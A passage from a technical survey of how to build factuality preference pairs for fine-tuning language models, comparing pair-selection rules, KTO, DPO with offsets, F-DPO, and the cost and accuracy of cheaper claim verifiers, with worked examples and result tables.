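where l_c and l_r are the lengths of the chosen and the rejected response. Other methods skip pairs and label each response as desirable or undesirable, depending on whether its score is above some cutoff. For the four responses above, the rules give:

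| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| All untied pairs | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D |
| Highest against lowest | A over D |
| Every gap of at least .2 | A over C, A over D, B over D, C over D |
| Widest gap above .1, similar length | B over D |
| Cutoff at the mean precision (.71) | A and B desirable, C and D undesirable |

A over D has the widest gap, but A is 40% shorter than D, so the pair fails the length rule. A is also too short to pair with B or C. B and C have similar lengths, but their gap of .05 is too small. That leaves B over D and C over D, and Chen and colleagues' rule keeps the pair with the wider gap. A, the most precise response, is therefore never a chosen example, and the model learns to favor an answer in which a quarter of the claims are unsupported.

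### What a score threshold does

Close pairs are the ones that random verifier errors reverse most often, so a minimum gap should lower label noise. To see by how much, suppose that ten responses have 20 claims each and that their true precision varies with a standard deviation of .10. The verifier makes independent errors at the rates used before (a = .10, b = .15). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the rules compare as follows:

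| Rule | Pairs kept | Label noise | Average measured gap | Average true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 25% | .12 | .08 |
| Gap above .1 | 51% | 13% | .19 | .13 |
| Gap above .2 | 18% | 5% | .27 | .18 |
| Widest of 45 | 2% | 3% | .33 | .22 |

The true gap counts as negative when a pair is reversed. A threshold of .1 halves both the label noise and the amount of data. The widest pair is the most reliable, but its measured gap also overstates the true gap by the most, .33 against .22. A pair is more likely to be the widest if the verifier happened to score one response too high and the other too low, so choosing the widest pair also selects for large errors.

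This selection bias is worst on prompts where all the responses are about equally accurate. If true precision varied with a standard deviation of only .03, the widest of the 45 measured gaps would still average .24. The true gap for that pair would average .03, and the label would be wrong 26% of the time. Nearly all such prompts would pass a threshold of .1. A threshold that works for a randomly chosen pair is therefore too low for the pair with the widest gap.

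Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with a threshold that removes few prompts. They started with about 4,000 prompts and ended with 3,700 pairs, so at least nine prompts in ten had a suitable pair. Their responses were longer than those in this example, which makes the scores less noisy. The base model made about 46 claims per response on the test prompts. With that many claims and the same error rates, the highest and lowest scores among ten equally accurate responses would still differ by about .15 on average. The length rule lowers this figure because it leaves fewer pairs to choose from.

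A higher threshold would remove more of these prompts, but it would also change what the training data covers. Responses tend to get similar scores when the model knows a subject well, or when the model knows almost nothing about it or the knowledge source contains almost nothing on it. With a threshold of .3, most of the remaining prompts would be about subjects the model partly knows. The model can probably learn the most from those prompts, since it can produce both good and bad answers to them. But it would then see few examples of how to answer when it knows very little.

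Lin and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of selection rules, using Llama-2 70B. The FActScore column gives the factual precision of the tuned model's biographies, and the win rate compares its answers to general requests with those of a model trained without factuality pairs:

| Rule | Pairs | FActScore | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | 3,315 | 44.9 | 51.7% |
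| Every gap of at least .2 | 5,126 | 45.0 | 50.7% |
| Highest against lowest on a combined score | 6,340 | 45.1 | 50.1% |

The combined score is five times the response's factual precision plus a rating of how well it follows the instruction. The three rules produced nearly the same factuality, even though the last one used almost twice as many pairs as the first. This may be because all three models trained for the same number of steps. At 500 steps of 64 pairs, with about half of the pairs chosen for factuality, the model would have trained on each of those pairs about five times under the first rule and three times under the second. The comparison gives little evidence about the best threshold, because Lin and colleagues tried only .2.

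### Matching length and quality

If the chosen responses are usually shorter, a model can lower its DPO loss by writing less, without becoming more accurate. Chen and colleagues expect this because removing false statements shortens a response. In the example, the chosen response is shorter in four of the six possible pairs. Chen and colleagues report that matching the lengths helps prevent much shorter answers, and they set both the length tolerance and the minimum gap at 0.1.

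Length matching also makes the chosen response more detailed relative to the rejected one. If two responses make the same number of claims, the more precise one has more supported claims. B has 27 supported claims and D has 12, so training on this pair doesn't reward saying less. Under the all-pairs rule, A beats B despite having only 18 supported claims.

The rule is less reliable when the number of claims per word varies. A 250-word response could contain mostly vague statements and a few safe claims and still match a detailed response in length. Matching the number of claims would address this, but the count depends on the extractor, which may split similar sentences differently.

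Length matching also removes many pairs. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 20%, only about 28% of pairs have lengths within 10% of each other. On average, that leaves about 12 of the 45 pairs from ten responses, or fewer than two of the six pairs from four responses.

Lin and colleagues controlled for quality instead of length. They had a model rate how well each response followed the instruction, on a scale from 1 to 5, and dropped a factuality pair if the two ratings differed by more than 0.5. This prevents a badly written but accurate response from being chosen over a well-written but less accurate one. It could also remove the clearest factuality pairs, if the model gives lower ratings to responses with factual errors.

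They also made factuality pairs only for prompts that call for facts. They used the model itself to classify whether a request needed knowledge from Wikipedia, so a request for a story about a pig on the moon would get no factuality pair. When they made factuality pairs for every prompt instead, FActScore rose from 45.0 to 46.8, but the win rate on general requests fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

### Labels without pairs

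FactAlign avoids choosing pairs by training with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a yes-or-no label for each response. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) traces KTO to prospect theory, a behavioral economics model in which people perceive gains and losses asymmetrically.

KTO starts from the change in a response's log-probability during training:

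r(x, y) = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

It compares this change with a baseline z₀, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model on average. Each response then gets a value:

v = λ_D · σ( β(r − z₀) ) if the response is desirable
v = λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − r) ) if it is undesirable

The loss is λ_D − v on a desirable response and λ_U − v on an undesirable one. The weights λ_D and λ_U determine how much each kind of label counts. With both weights at 1 and β = .1, every response starts with a loss of .50. If z₀ has risen to 2, a desirable response whose log-probability has risen by 5 has a loss of 1 − σ(.3) = .43, and an undesirable one whose log-probability has fallen by 5 has a loss of 1 − σ(.7) = .33.

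Wrong labels affect KTO and DPO differently. KTO's gradient on a response is proportional to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where z is the quantity inside σ. This factor is largest at z = 0 and shrinks as z moves away from 0 in either direction. It is .25 at the start of training and .05 at z = −3, where the label strongly contradicts the model. In DPO, a pair that contradicts the model this strongly has a weight of .95. KTO therefore learns little from labels that the model has already moved far away from, whether they are wrong or just hard to learn.

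*KTO* (2024) tested whether the method implicitly depends on pairs by discarding up to 90% of the desirable examples from a paired dataset. Most undesirable examples then had no preferred counterpart, but a Llama-7B model trained this way still matched or outperformed one trained with DPO.

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, label a response as desirable if its F1@100 is above .75. They use this cutoff for all models and prompts rather than computing it from the model's average score. When they tried other cutoffs on Gemma-2B, F1@100 after one round of training was 74.3 with a cutoff of .65, 77.1 with .75 and 73.7 with .85. They suggest that .75 worked best because it gave about as many desirable as undesirable labels. If KTO tolerates unbalanced data as well as its original paper reports, this balance should matter less than they think. They also seem to have run each setting only once,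 so some of the difference of about three points could be chance.

Only long responses can pass the cutoff. With K = 100, a response needs more than 60 claims to score above .75, even if every claim is supported. All four responses in the example, including A, would be undesirable. At the untuned Gemma model's 77% precision, a response would need about 94 claims. That model averaged 67 on the test prompts.

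The results are what one would expect from such a cutoff:

| Model | Claims before | Claims after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 66.8 | 135.1 | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Phi3-Mini | 81.5 | 106.7 | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 121.5 | 132.6 | 71.9% | 78.5% |

Gemma could gain the most from writing more, and its number of claims doubled while its precision rose by only two points. Llama already wrote long answers and improved mainly in precision. The training data also included general preference data, which tends to favor longer answers, so the cutoff can't be the only cause.

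A fixed cutoff also mixes the quality of a response with the difficulty of its prompt. All ten responses may be labeled undesirable if the subject is obscure, or desirable if it is famous. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so its difficulty affects both scores and largely cancels out. With single labels, training can lower the probability of everything the model says about a subject that Wikipedia barely covers. But KTO keeps the prompts that pair rules discard, and it can use those undesirable labels to discourage long answers about subjects the model doesn't know.

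Another advantage of single labels is that they can apply to parts of a response. When B is the chosen response in a DPO pair, training raises the probability of its nine unsupported claims along with the other 27. Huang and Chen add a second KTO loss for individual sentences, labeling a sentence desirable only if all its claims are supported. Without this loss, Gemma's precision after one round was 73.3%, below the untuned model's 77.4%. With it, precision was 78.4%. The labels for whole responses seem to have encouraged longer answers, while the sentence labels kept them accurate.

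Requiring every claim in a sentence to pass makes the sentence labels sensitive to false rejections. If a verifier rejects 15% of true claims and its errors are independent, about 48% of correct sentences with four claims would get an undesirable label. Huang and Chen set this requirement without testing a looser one.

### A margin that follows the score

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, make training depend on the size of the score margin by subtracting an offset Δ inside the loss:

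L = −E[ log σ( h − Δ ) ]
Δ = α · f( score(y⁺) − score(y⁻) )

Here h is the preference gap from the DPO loss, f is an increasing function, and α sets the strength of the offset Δ, which is a loss margin. With α = 0 this is ordinary DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) uses the same general form to describe several later methods, some of which define h differently or use one margin for all pairs.

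The weight on a pair changes from σ(−h) to σ(Δ − h), so a pair with a large offset pushes harder and continues to push for longer. Suppose f leaves the score difference unchanged and α is 10. At the start of training, the pairs from the example have these weights:

| Pair | Score margin | Offset | Weight with DPO | Weight with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | .05 | 0.5 | .50 | .62 |
| B over D | .25 | 2.5 | .50 | .92 |
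| A over D | .40 | 4.0 | .50 | .98 |

With α = 1, the weights would be .51, .56 and .60, so the offset would barely matter. Because precision lies between 0 and 1, a builder needs a fairly large α for the offset to have much effect. But a large offset can't fix a badly chosen pair. It would make the pair A over D push the model harder toward short answers, because the loss has no term for length.

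Amini and colleagues first tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They scored the reviews with a sentiment classifier and compared models by average score and distance from the original model. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model has a higher score at the same or a smaller distance. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, every model on the front had been trained with an offset, and with 7,500 pairs, 66% had. In a similar test on avoiding toxic text, the share was 100% with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. They also tested the method on summaries rated by people, where its summaries beat human-written ones more often, on average, than DPO's did.

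These results are weaker evidence for factuality than they look. In the film review test, the classifier that set the offsets also defined what counted as a good review, so every score margin was correct. A claim verifier's scores are noisy, and its errors often contribute to the largest margins.

### F-DPO

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) presents F-DPO, a method that uses a loss margin specifically for factuality. Each response has a label h_y, which is 0 if the response is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. F-DPO doesn't split responses into claims or retrieve evidence.

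They started from about 80,000 general preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label every response. Under its very strict instructions, a vague statement, an unverifiable claim or a missing critical fact was enough for a label of 1. To get more pairs with a clear difference, they also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three plausible errors.

The first step of the method is label flipping. If the preferred response has a hallucination and the rejected one doesn't, F-DPO swaps them. Tian and colleagues' recipe doesn't need this step because it orders pairs by factuality from the start. The second step is a margin in the loss:

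L = −E[ log σ( β( m − λ·Δh ) ) ]

where m is the preference gap before multiplication by β. Δh is the label of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one. After flipping, Δh is 1 if only the rejected response has a hallucination and 0 if the labels are equal. Of the 45,000 final pairs, 20,000 had a difference of 1. Both responses were factual in 15,000 and hallucinated in 10,000, and F-DPO trains on these exactly as DPO would.

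F-DPO is thus a form of DPO with an offset that is either 0 or βλ. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend λ = 100. If β is .1, a common value, the offset is 10, and the weight on a pair with a factual difference starts at .99995 instead of .50. The weight would stay above .99 until m reached about 54, whereas the earlier worked case ended at a gap of 10. The loss therefore favors the factual response with almost constant strength. This may explain why they found similar results for λ between 50 and 100, since the weight already starts at .99 when λ = 50.

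The table gives the share of answers on held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality:

| Model | Untuned | DPO | DPO with flipping | Margin only | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
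| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Flipping and the margin each helped on all five models, and combining them worked best on all but Gemma-2-9B, where flipping alone did slightly better. Chaduvula and colleagues also tested two smaller models without separating the two steps. F-DPO lowered the rate from 43.2% to 30.0% on Llama-3.2-1B, but raised it from the untuned model's 9.8% to 11.6% on Gemma-2-2B.

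The margin may help partly by reducing the influence of wrongly ordered pairs. Without flipping, such a pair has Δh = −1. If the formula uses that value, the offset becomes −10 and the pair's weight falls to almost zero. "Margin only" would then suppress the wrongly ordered pairs as well as emphasize the correctly ordered ones.

Dropping the 10,000 pairs in which both responses had hallucinations raised the average factuality score on four of five models. It lowered the share of low-scoring answers on two models and raised it on three, so keeping these pairs has no clear benefit. Training Qwen2.5-14B on half of the data gave the same share of low-scoring answers as training on all of it, 1.2%, while training on a quarter gave 5.0%.

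The improvement is much smaller outside the training distribution. On AlpacaEval's general requests, F-DPO changed every model's average factuality score by less than 0.2 points out of 10 compared with the untuned version. Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points on the held-out prompts but lost 0.15 on AlpacaEval. Most models already scored above 8 on AlpacaEval, which left limited room for improvement.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at choosing the one correct answer rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. Ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. Choosing between true and plausible false statements resembles the training on corrupted answers, so the gain may not carry over to long answers.

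GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so a model could score higher by learning GPT-4o-mini's preferences. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (r = .8), but they seem to measure more than accuracy. In one published example, it gave an answer a factuality score of 1 because the answer encouraged someone to break encryption illegally, and it gave a partial refusal by the F-DPO model a 9.

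The synthetic errors have a clear advantage over retrieved claim scores because an answer with deliberately inserted mistakes is very likely to be worse than the original, and the two usually have similar length and style. But the mistakes a model makes when writing about an obscure person may look nothing like the inserted ones. The factual responses also came from other sources, and Lin and colleagues' retrieval experiment suggests that such responses can train a model to assert things it doesn't know.

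### Offsets and wrong labels

A loss margin increases the influence of wrong labels as well as right ones. With 24% of similar pairs reversed at random, ordinary DPO stops strengthening the preference when h reaches 1.15. An offset of 10 on every pair moves that point to about 10.8. The model still learns the right order, but the noise no longer keeps its preference moderate. For pairs like the one with the missing teaching career, which get the wrong label 92% of the time, the same offset moves the stopping point from −2.4 to about −12.4, so the model would favor the less accurate response far more strongly.

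An offset that grows with the score margin is safer against random errors than a constant one, because it gives close pairs little extra weight. But the margin doesn't account for how many claims it is based on. Suppose one pair has scores of 4/4 and 2/4, a margin of .50, and another has scores of 30/40 and 20/40, a margin of .25. With the verifier error rates used above, the first margin is about 2.1 times the standard deviation of its random error, and the second is about 3.3 times. The second margin is more reliable, but Amini and colleagues' formula would give that pair the smaller offset.

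A builder could divide each margin by its standard deviation and use the result as a threshold or an offset. This would favor longer responses, because scores based on more claims are more precise, so the builder would also need to match responses by length. Chaduvula and colleagues used yes-or-no labels, and Amini and colleagues did not test factuality, so neither study shows whether an offset based on claim scores from retrieved evidence would work better than dropping pairs with small margins.

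## What labeling costs and what cheaper verifiers give up

A labeling pipeline has to check the claims in every sampled response, including responses that never enter a preference pair. For m prompts with n responses each, the cost is roughly

cost = m · n · ( e + k · (s + v) )

where e is the cost of extracting the claims from one response, k is the number of claims per response, s is the cost of one search and v is the cost of one verdict. The formula leaves out the cost of writing the responses, which is usually small compared with checking them.

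Suppose a builder samples 10 responses to each of 4,000 prompts, and each response contains 25 claims. Scoring the 40,000 responses takes one million searches and one million verdicts, plus the calls that extract the claims. *VeriFastScore* reports that VeriScore makes about 60 calls for an average response: 14 for extraction (one per sentence), 23 searches and 23 verdicts. At that ratio of calls to claims, the whole job takes about 2.6 million calls. If the builder keeps one pair per prompt, each training pair requires 250 verdicts. Human fact-checkers would cost $160,000 at $4 per response, the rate Min and colleagues paid.

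The original VeriScore would take 1,333 hours, or 56 days, to score 40,000 responses one after another at two minutes each. The faster version by Chen and colleagues would take about 56 hours at five seconds each.

### Shorter waits and less computation

The original VeriScore runs most steps one at a time. Chen and colleagues changed it to send the extraction requests for all sentences of a response in one batch, then the verdict requests for all claims in another. Their version runs searches asynchronously, sending new queries without waiting for earlier results. Eight copies of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B handle extraction and verdicts on 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

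This shortens the wait without removing any searches or verdicts, and it may not save GPU time. If each response used all 32 GPUs for five seconds, the fast version would take 160 GPU-seconds per response, compared with 120 for the original on a single H100. Its real figure should be lower, because many responses probably share the servers. The fast version also uses a much larger model than the original, so its verdicts can differ. When Chen and colleagues scored the finished model with the original VeriScore, precision had still risen by 23 points, which suggests the fast version's scores are good enough for training.

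A direct measurement comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, who scored 50 responses with three methods on two H100s. They ran each method first in sequence and then with up to 100 requests at once. All three used models with 14 billion parameters, and the figures are averages per response:

| Method | Time in sequence | Time in parallel | Searches | Input tokens | Output tokens |
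|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 s | 10.6 s | 52 | 55,666 | 5,702 |
| VeriScore | 235 s | 10.9 s | 33 | 335,910 | 3,443 |
| Their own method | 57 s | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,458 | 855 |

The search and token counts come from the sequential runs, but they barely changed in parallel. VeriScore ran about 21 times faster in parallel, while its token count fell by less than 1%. Running it in parallel would therefore save almost nothing for someone who pays per search and per token, but it would save money for someone who rents GPUs by the hour, because the GPUs spend less time idle.

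At these rates, VeriScore would use 1.3 million searches and 13.4 billion input tokens for 40,000 responses. Suppose 1,000 searches cost $1, a million input tokens $0.20 and a million output tokens $0.60 (invented prices, since real ones change often). The searches would then cost about $1,300 and the tokens about $2,800. Because a cheaper verifier doesn't reduce the search bill, halving the price of a verdict would save at most a third of the total.

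Delay matters most in online training, where the training GPUs sit idle until the scores arrive. For offline labels, a two-day delay is usually acceptable, and the number of searches and tokens matters more.

### What a cheap verifier has to preserve

A preference label records only which of two responses scored higher, so a cheaper scorer produces the same labels as an expensive one even if it scores every response 0.20 lower. But its labels are useless if it ranks the responses to each prompt at random, even when its average score for each prompt is correct.

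Researchers often compare two scorers by the correlation r between their scores over a large set of responses, and this can hide poor labels. Let B be the share of the variance in the costly scores that comes from differences between prompts, such as famous and obscure subjects. Suppose that the cheap scorer gets each prompt's average exactly right and that its scores vary as much as the costly ones. Then

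r = B + (1 − B) · r_w

where r_w is the correlation among responses to the same prompt. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two scorers put a share 1/2 + arcsin(r_w)/π of same-prompt pairs in the same order. An overall correlation of .80 is compatible with very different label quality:

| B | r_w | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| .3 | .71 | 75% |
| .5 | .60 | 70% |
| .7 | .33 | 61% |
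| .8 | 0 | 50% |

In the last row, the cheap scorer's labels agree with the expensive scorer's no more often than chance. If the cheap scorer also makes errors in the prompt averages, r_w must be higher than the table shows, so the table's figures are pessimistic. But B can easily be large. The untuned Llama model that Chen and colleagues tested averaged 22% precision on one set of prompts and 60% on another.

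Among the cheaper methods below, *VeriFastScore* reports correlations across responses and across models. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, and Li and colleagues report accuracy on single claims. None of their main results includes how often a cheap and a costly scorer rank two responses to the same prompt in the same order.

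A builder can measure this share at little cost. Scoring one pair from each of 300 prompts with both methods takes 600 expensive scores, or 1.5% of the 40,000. If the two methods agree on 80% of the pairs, the estimate is uncertain by about plus or minus five percentage points. Because the expensive scorer also makes mistakes, the result measures how often the cheap scorer's labels differ from the expensive one's, not how often they are correct.

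### Smaller verifiers

The simplest saving is to have a small model give the verdicts. This lowers v and leaves extraction and search as they were. Xie and colleagues compared several verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark collection described earlier. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones. In terms of the error rates a and b used earlier, balanced accuracy is 1 − (a + b)/2, so doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 1 − a − b, the factor by which a true difference in precision shrinks:

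| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, without special training | 66.4% | .33 |
| Llama-3-70B, without special training | 72.6% | .45 |
| MiniCheck (a small version) | 74.7% | .49 |
| FenCE (8 billion parameters) | 74.7% | .49 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | .51 |

By this measure, MiniCheck is almost as good as GPT-4. For the earlier pair of responses, with 14 and 12 true claims out of 20, the chance of reversing the preference is about 36% with either verifier and 41% with the untrained Llama-3-8B, assuming false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. These rates are probably too high for ordinary biographies, because the benchmark is hard and some of its labels are wrong. The wrong labels may also hide a difference between small and large verifiers, as Seo and colleagues' corrected scores suggest.

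Xie and colleagues built the verifier FenCE from Llama-3-8B. It writes a short critique of each claim before giving a verdict of supported, contradictory or unverified. To train it, they started with public datasets in which people had judged claims against documents. Llama-3-70B wrote a critique and a verdict for each example, and they kept only the examples where its verdict matched the human one. They also added new documents from a search engine, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph (a database of facts about people and things), using the same test. Training on the original datasets alone gave a balanced accuracy of 71.8%. Adding the critiques raised it to 73.7%, and adding the new documents raised it to 74.7%.

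The critiques make each verdict longer, so FenCE saves less than its size suggests. But the model being trained can use the critiques to correct its own answer, which it couldn't do with a bare verdict.

Xie and colleagues tested the labels by training Llama-3-8B-chat on them. They ran three existing recipes twice, once with the untrained chat model as verifier and once with FenCE. The figures are the share of correct facts in biographies of 100 people, which was 51.0% before any training:

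| Recipe | Untrained verifier | FenCE |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the highest-scoring response | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Pairs of sampled responses, as in Tian and colleagues | 58.5% | 60.9% |
| Corrected responses preferred to the originals | 57.2% | 58.9% |

A better verifier helped every time, by two to four percentage points. But FenCE was used with the three search tools, so some of the gain may come from better evidence. The evaluation also got its evidence from those tools, which could favor models trained on labels made with them.

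Their full method also changes the responses, which raised the share to 65.4%. When FenCE rejects a claim, the method asks the model being trained, without giving it any evidence, whether the claim is true. If the model answers "unknown", the method deletes the claim; otherwise, the model corrects it. This avoids training the model to state facts it has barely learned. The revised responses also need scoring, which roughly doubles the cost of scoring. Revising the responses added 4.5 points, nearly twice what the change to FenCE and its tools had added with ordinary pairs.

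### One pass over the whole response

*VeriFastScore* replaces the whole chain with a single call to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The program uses each sentence of the response as a search query and joins the results into one text of about 4,000 tokens. The model reads this text along with the response and lists claims, marking each as supported or unsupported. Searching by sentence takes 14 searches per response instead of 23, which accounts for the 39% saving in search fees.

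The paper reports an overall speedup of 6.6 times, but its average times, 104.4 seconds for VeriScore and 23.0 seconds for the new method, give a ratio of 4.5. The 6.6 figure may be an average of the speedups on individual responses. At 23 seconds each, 40,000 responses would take about 256 hours if processed one at a time.

The scores correlate with VeriScore's at .80 across responses and .94 across 12 language models. Both correlations are for a version of F1@K in which recall counts all extracted claims, supported or not. Two scorers that find similar numbers of claims will therefore agree to some extent even if their verdicts differ. The .94 matters little for labeling, because averaging over 100 prompts removes most of the errors that would reverse the label on a single pair.

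Of the claims that VeriScore extracted, the new model gave the same verdict on 66%, gave a different verdict on 18%, and missed 15%. The two agreed on 79% of the claims that both found. If disagreements were equally common among supported and unsupported claims, the average gap that the new model measures between two responses would be 58% of the gap that VeriScore measures.

Some of the disagreements are probably VeriScore's mistakes. In one published example, a response said that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can bring sudden rainstorms. VeriScore turned this into a claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to rainstorms and rejected it, while the new model extracted the claim correctly and accepted it. But the new model also learned some of VeriScore's errors because its training labels came from VeriScore.

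The training is essential. When GPT-4o was given three worked examples of the task instead, it found no claims in 29% of cases, and its scores correlated with VeriScore's at only .33. The researchers also tried having a model output only a score without listing claims, which would be faster still but was less accurate. They consider even the one-pass version too slow for online training, though it should be fast enough for labeling pairs offline.

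### One verdict per sentence

ANAH-v2, a model that annotates hallucinations, judges sentences instead of claims. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used it to label training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A response's score is the share of its sentences without a hallucination, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt form the pair. ANAH-v2 needs one call per sentence, so a response with 14 sentences and 23 claims takes 14 model calls. Extracting claims from each sentence and then checking each claim would take 37.

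Scoring sentences instead of claims loses resolution. Two responses might each have ten sentences of four claims, with five false claims per response. If one has its errors in five different sentences and the other has them all in two, both have a claim precision of .88, but their sentence scores are .50 and .80. A label based on sentence scores would favor the response with errors in fewer sentences, even though both make the same number of false claims.

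Short responses make the score even coarser. The untuned model's test answers averaged about five sentences, so changing one verdict moves the score by about .19, compared with .04 for precision computed over 25 claims.

The labels worked well in training all the same. Gu and colleagues compared them with labels from FActScore, using 177 test questions on subjects that were not in the training set:

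| Training | Judged by ANAH-v2 | Judged by FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO, FActScore labels | 56.8% | 22.7% |
| DPO, ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| DPO with masking, ANAH-v2 labels | 77.5% | 25.6% |

With plain DPO, the ANAH-v2 labels lead by 11.6 points when ANAH-v2 is also the judge and by only 0.8 when FActScore is. As with the hospital summaries, the independent judge's result is the safer estimate, and it suggests that sentence labels are at least no worse than claim labels here. This may not hold for other kinds of text, because ANAH-v2 had been trained on questions of this type and Gu and colleagues didn't rely on it to judge biographies.

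Training can also use sentence labels directly in the loss, as FactAlign does. Masking makes DPO skip the incorrect sentences in the chosen response and the correct sentences in the rejected one. According to both judges, this improved the model further, and it required no extra labeling.

### Checking claims in advance

Li and colleagues move all retrieval to a preparation stage. They sample eight responses per prompt from the base model, extract the claims, and use a 72-billion-parameter model to check each one against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. After removing duplicates and unimportant claims, they turn the supported ones into a checklist of about 11 facts per prompt. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a truthfulness model, which estimates without evidence how likely a claim is to be true.

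During training, another model compares each new response with the checklist. If the response agrees with N_c items, contradicts N_x and omits N_m, two parts of its score are

recall = N_c / (N_c + N_x + N_m)
precision = N_c / (N_c + N_x)

The third part is the average truthfulness of all claims in the response, including those outside the checklist. Suppose a response states six of 11 checklist items correctly, contradicts one and omits four. Its recall is .55 and its precision is .86. If its average truthfulness is .80, the weights that worked best in online training (1/4 for recall, 1/4 for precision and 1/2 for truthfulness) give a total of .75, before smaller terms for quality, length and format.

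Computing these scores took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. The preparation took about 20 hours, so the method takes less elapsed time overall after 78 steps. Li and colleagues calculate that a 100-step run saves 25.8 hours, but this excludes the preparation. The first run saves about six hours when the preparation is included.

They describe the prepared material as reusable for other models. However, they built separate checklists and truthfulness models for their 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, because the method is meant to capture what each base model knows. Reuse most clearly brings savings when the same model is run repeatedly.

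The method may save nothing when a builder needs only a single round of offline pairs. Preparing the 14-billion-parameter version took about 693,000 verdicts on samples from 13,230 prompts. A builder who samples eight responses per prompt and checks all their claims could use the resulting verdicts to rank the responses directly.

The truthfulness model classified 83% of claims correctly on a test where half were true. That corresponds to a factor 1 − a − b of about .67, although the test isn't comparable with LLM-AggreFact. The model's training set left out claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted, which were more than four times as common as refuted ones. Its scores for these claims are therefore largely a matter of chance, and labels from Wikipedia were already least reliable for them.

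Li and colleagues also used both kinds of score to label offline pairs. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a 14-billion-parameter model, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and trained with DPO. The table gives precision on four sets of prompts and the win rate against the untuned model on one of them, LongFact, with GPT-4.1 as judge:

| Labels | Biographies | LongWiki | LongFact | Factory | Win rate |
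|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 53.2% | 76.0% | 28.6% | – |
| FActScore | 53.0% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 30.8% | 47.2% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 54.9% | 58.4% | 77.9% | 31.2% | 56.9% |

The prepared scores gave slightly better results on every set. This is the best evidence that labels can be computed with little compute without harming the tuned model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier. The checklist also rewards coverage, while FActScore measures only precision, so the advantage could come from the scoring formula. Both sets of labels also relied on retrieval, though one used it at an earlier stage.

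### The model's own confidence

A pipeline can avoid the knowledge source by trusting claims that the model makes consistently. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) labels pairs by how far single facts agree across several sampled responses. The method, ACPO, beat a supervised baseline by 1.95 points on average across two models and two sets of prompts. It would catch the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, but it would count a falsehood that the model repeats every time as reliable, and so could not correct it. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, pairs labeled by a model's judgment of its own claims gave 56.8% correct facts, slightly below the 58.5% from pairs labeled with retrieved evidence.

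### Spending a fixed budget

A builder with a budget for 40,000 scored responses can spread them over many prompts or concentrate them on a few. The calculation below uses the assumptions from the discussion of score thresholds: 20 claims per response, true precision with a standard deviation of .10 within a prompt, and independent verifier errors with a = .10 and b = .15. For each prompt, it keeps the pair of responses with the widest measured gap.

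As an exchange rate between noisy and clean pairs, the last column uses Chowdhury and colleagues' result for random flips and multiplies the number of pairs by (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the label noise:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Label noise | Average true gap | Equivalent clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 25% | .08 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 13,333 | 16% | .12 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 8% | .16 | 5,600 |
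| 10 | 4,000 | 3% | .22 | 3,500 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1% | .26 | 1,900 |

Under a simple model, three to five responses per prompt work best. If a pair's value also grows in proportion to the true gap in factuality between its responses, five is better than three. Using ten, the usual number, gives cleaner labels, but the improvement doesn't justify the added expense unless prompts are scarce. The model ignores the option of keeping several pairs per prompt.

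The same exchange rate limits the value of a better verifier. With two responses per prompt, a perfect verifier would raise the number of equivalent pairs from 5,000 to 20,000, so it is worth paying at most four times as much for it as for the imperfect one. With ten responses per prompt, it would raise the number by only about 13%, though it would also find pairs with a larger true gap (.31 instead of .22).

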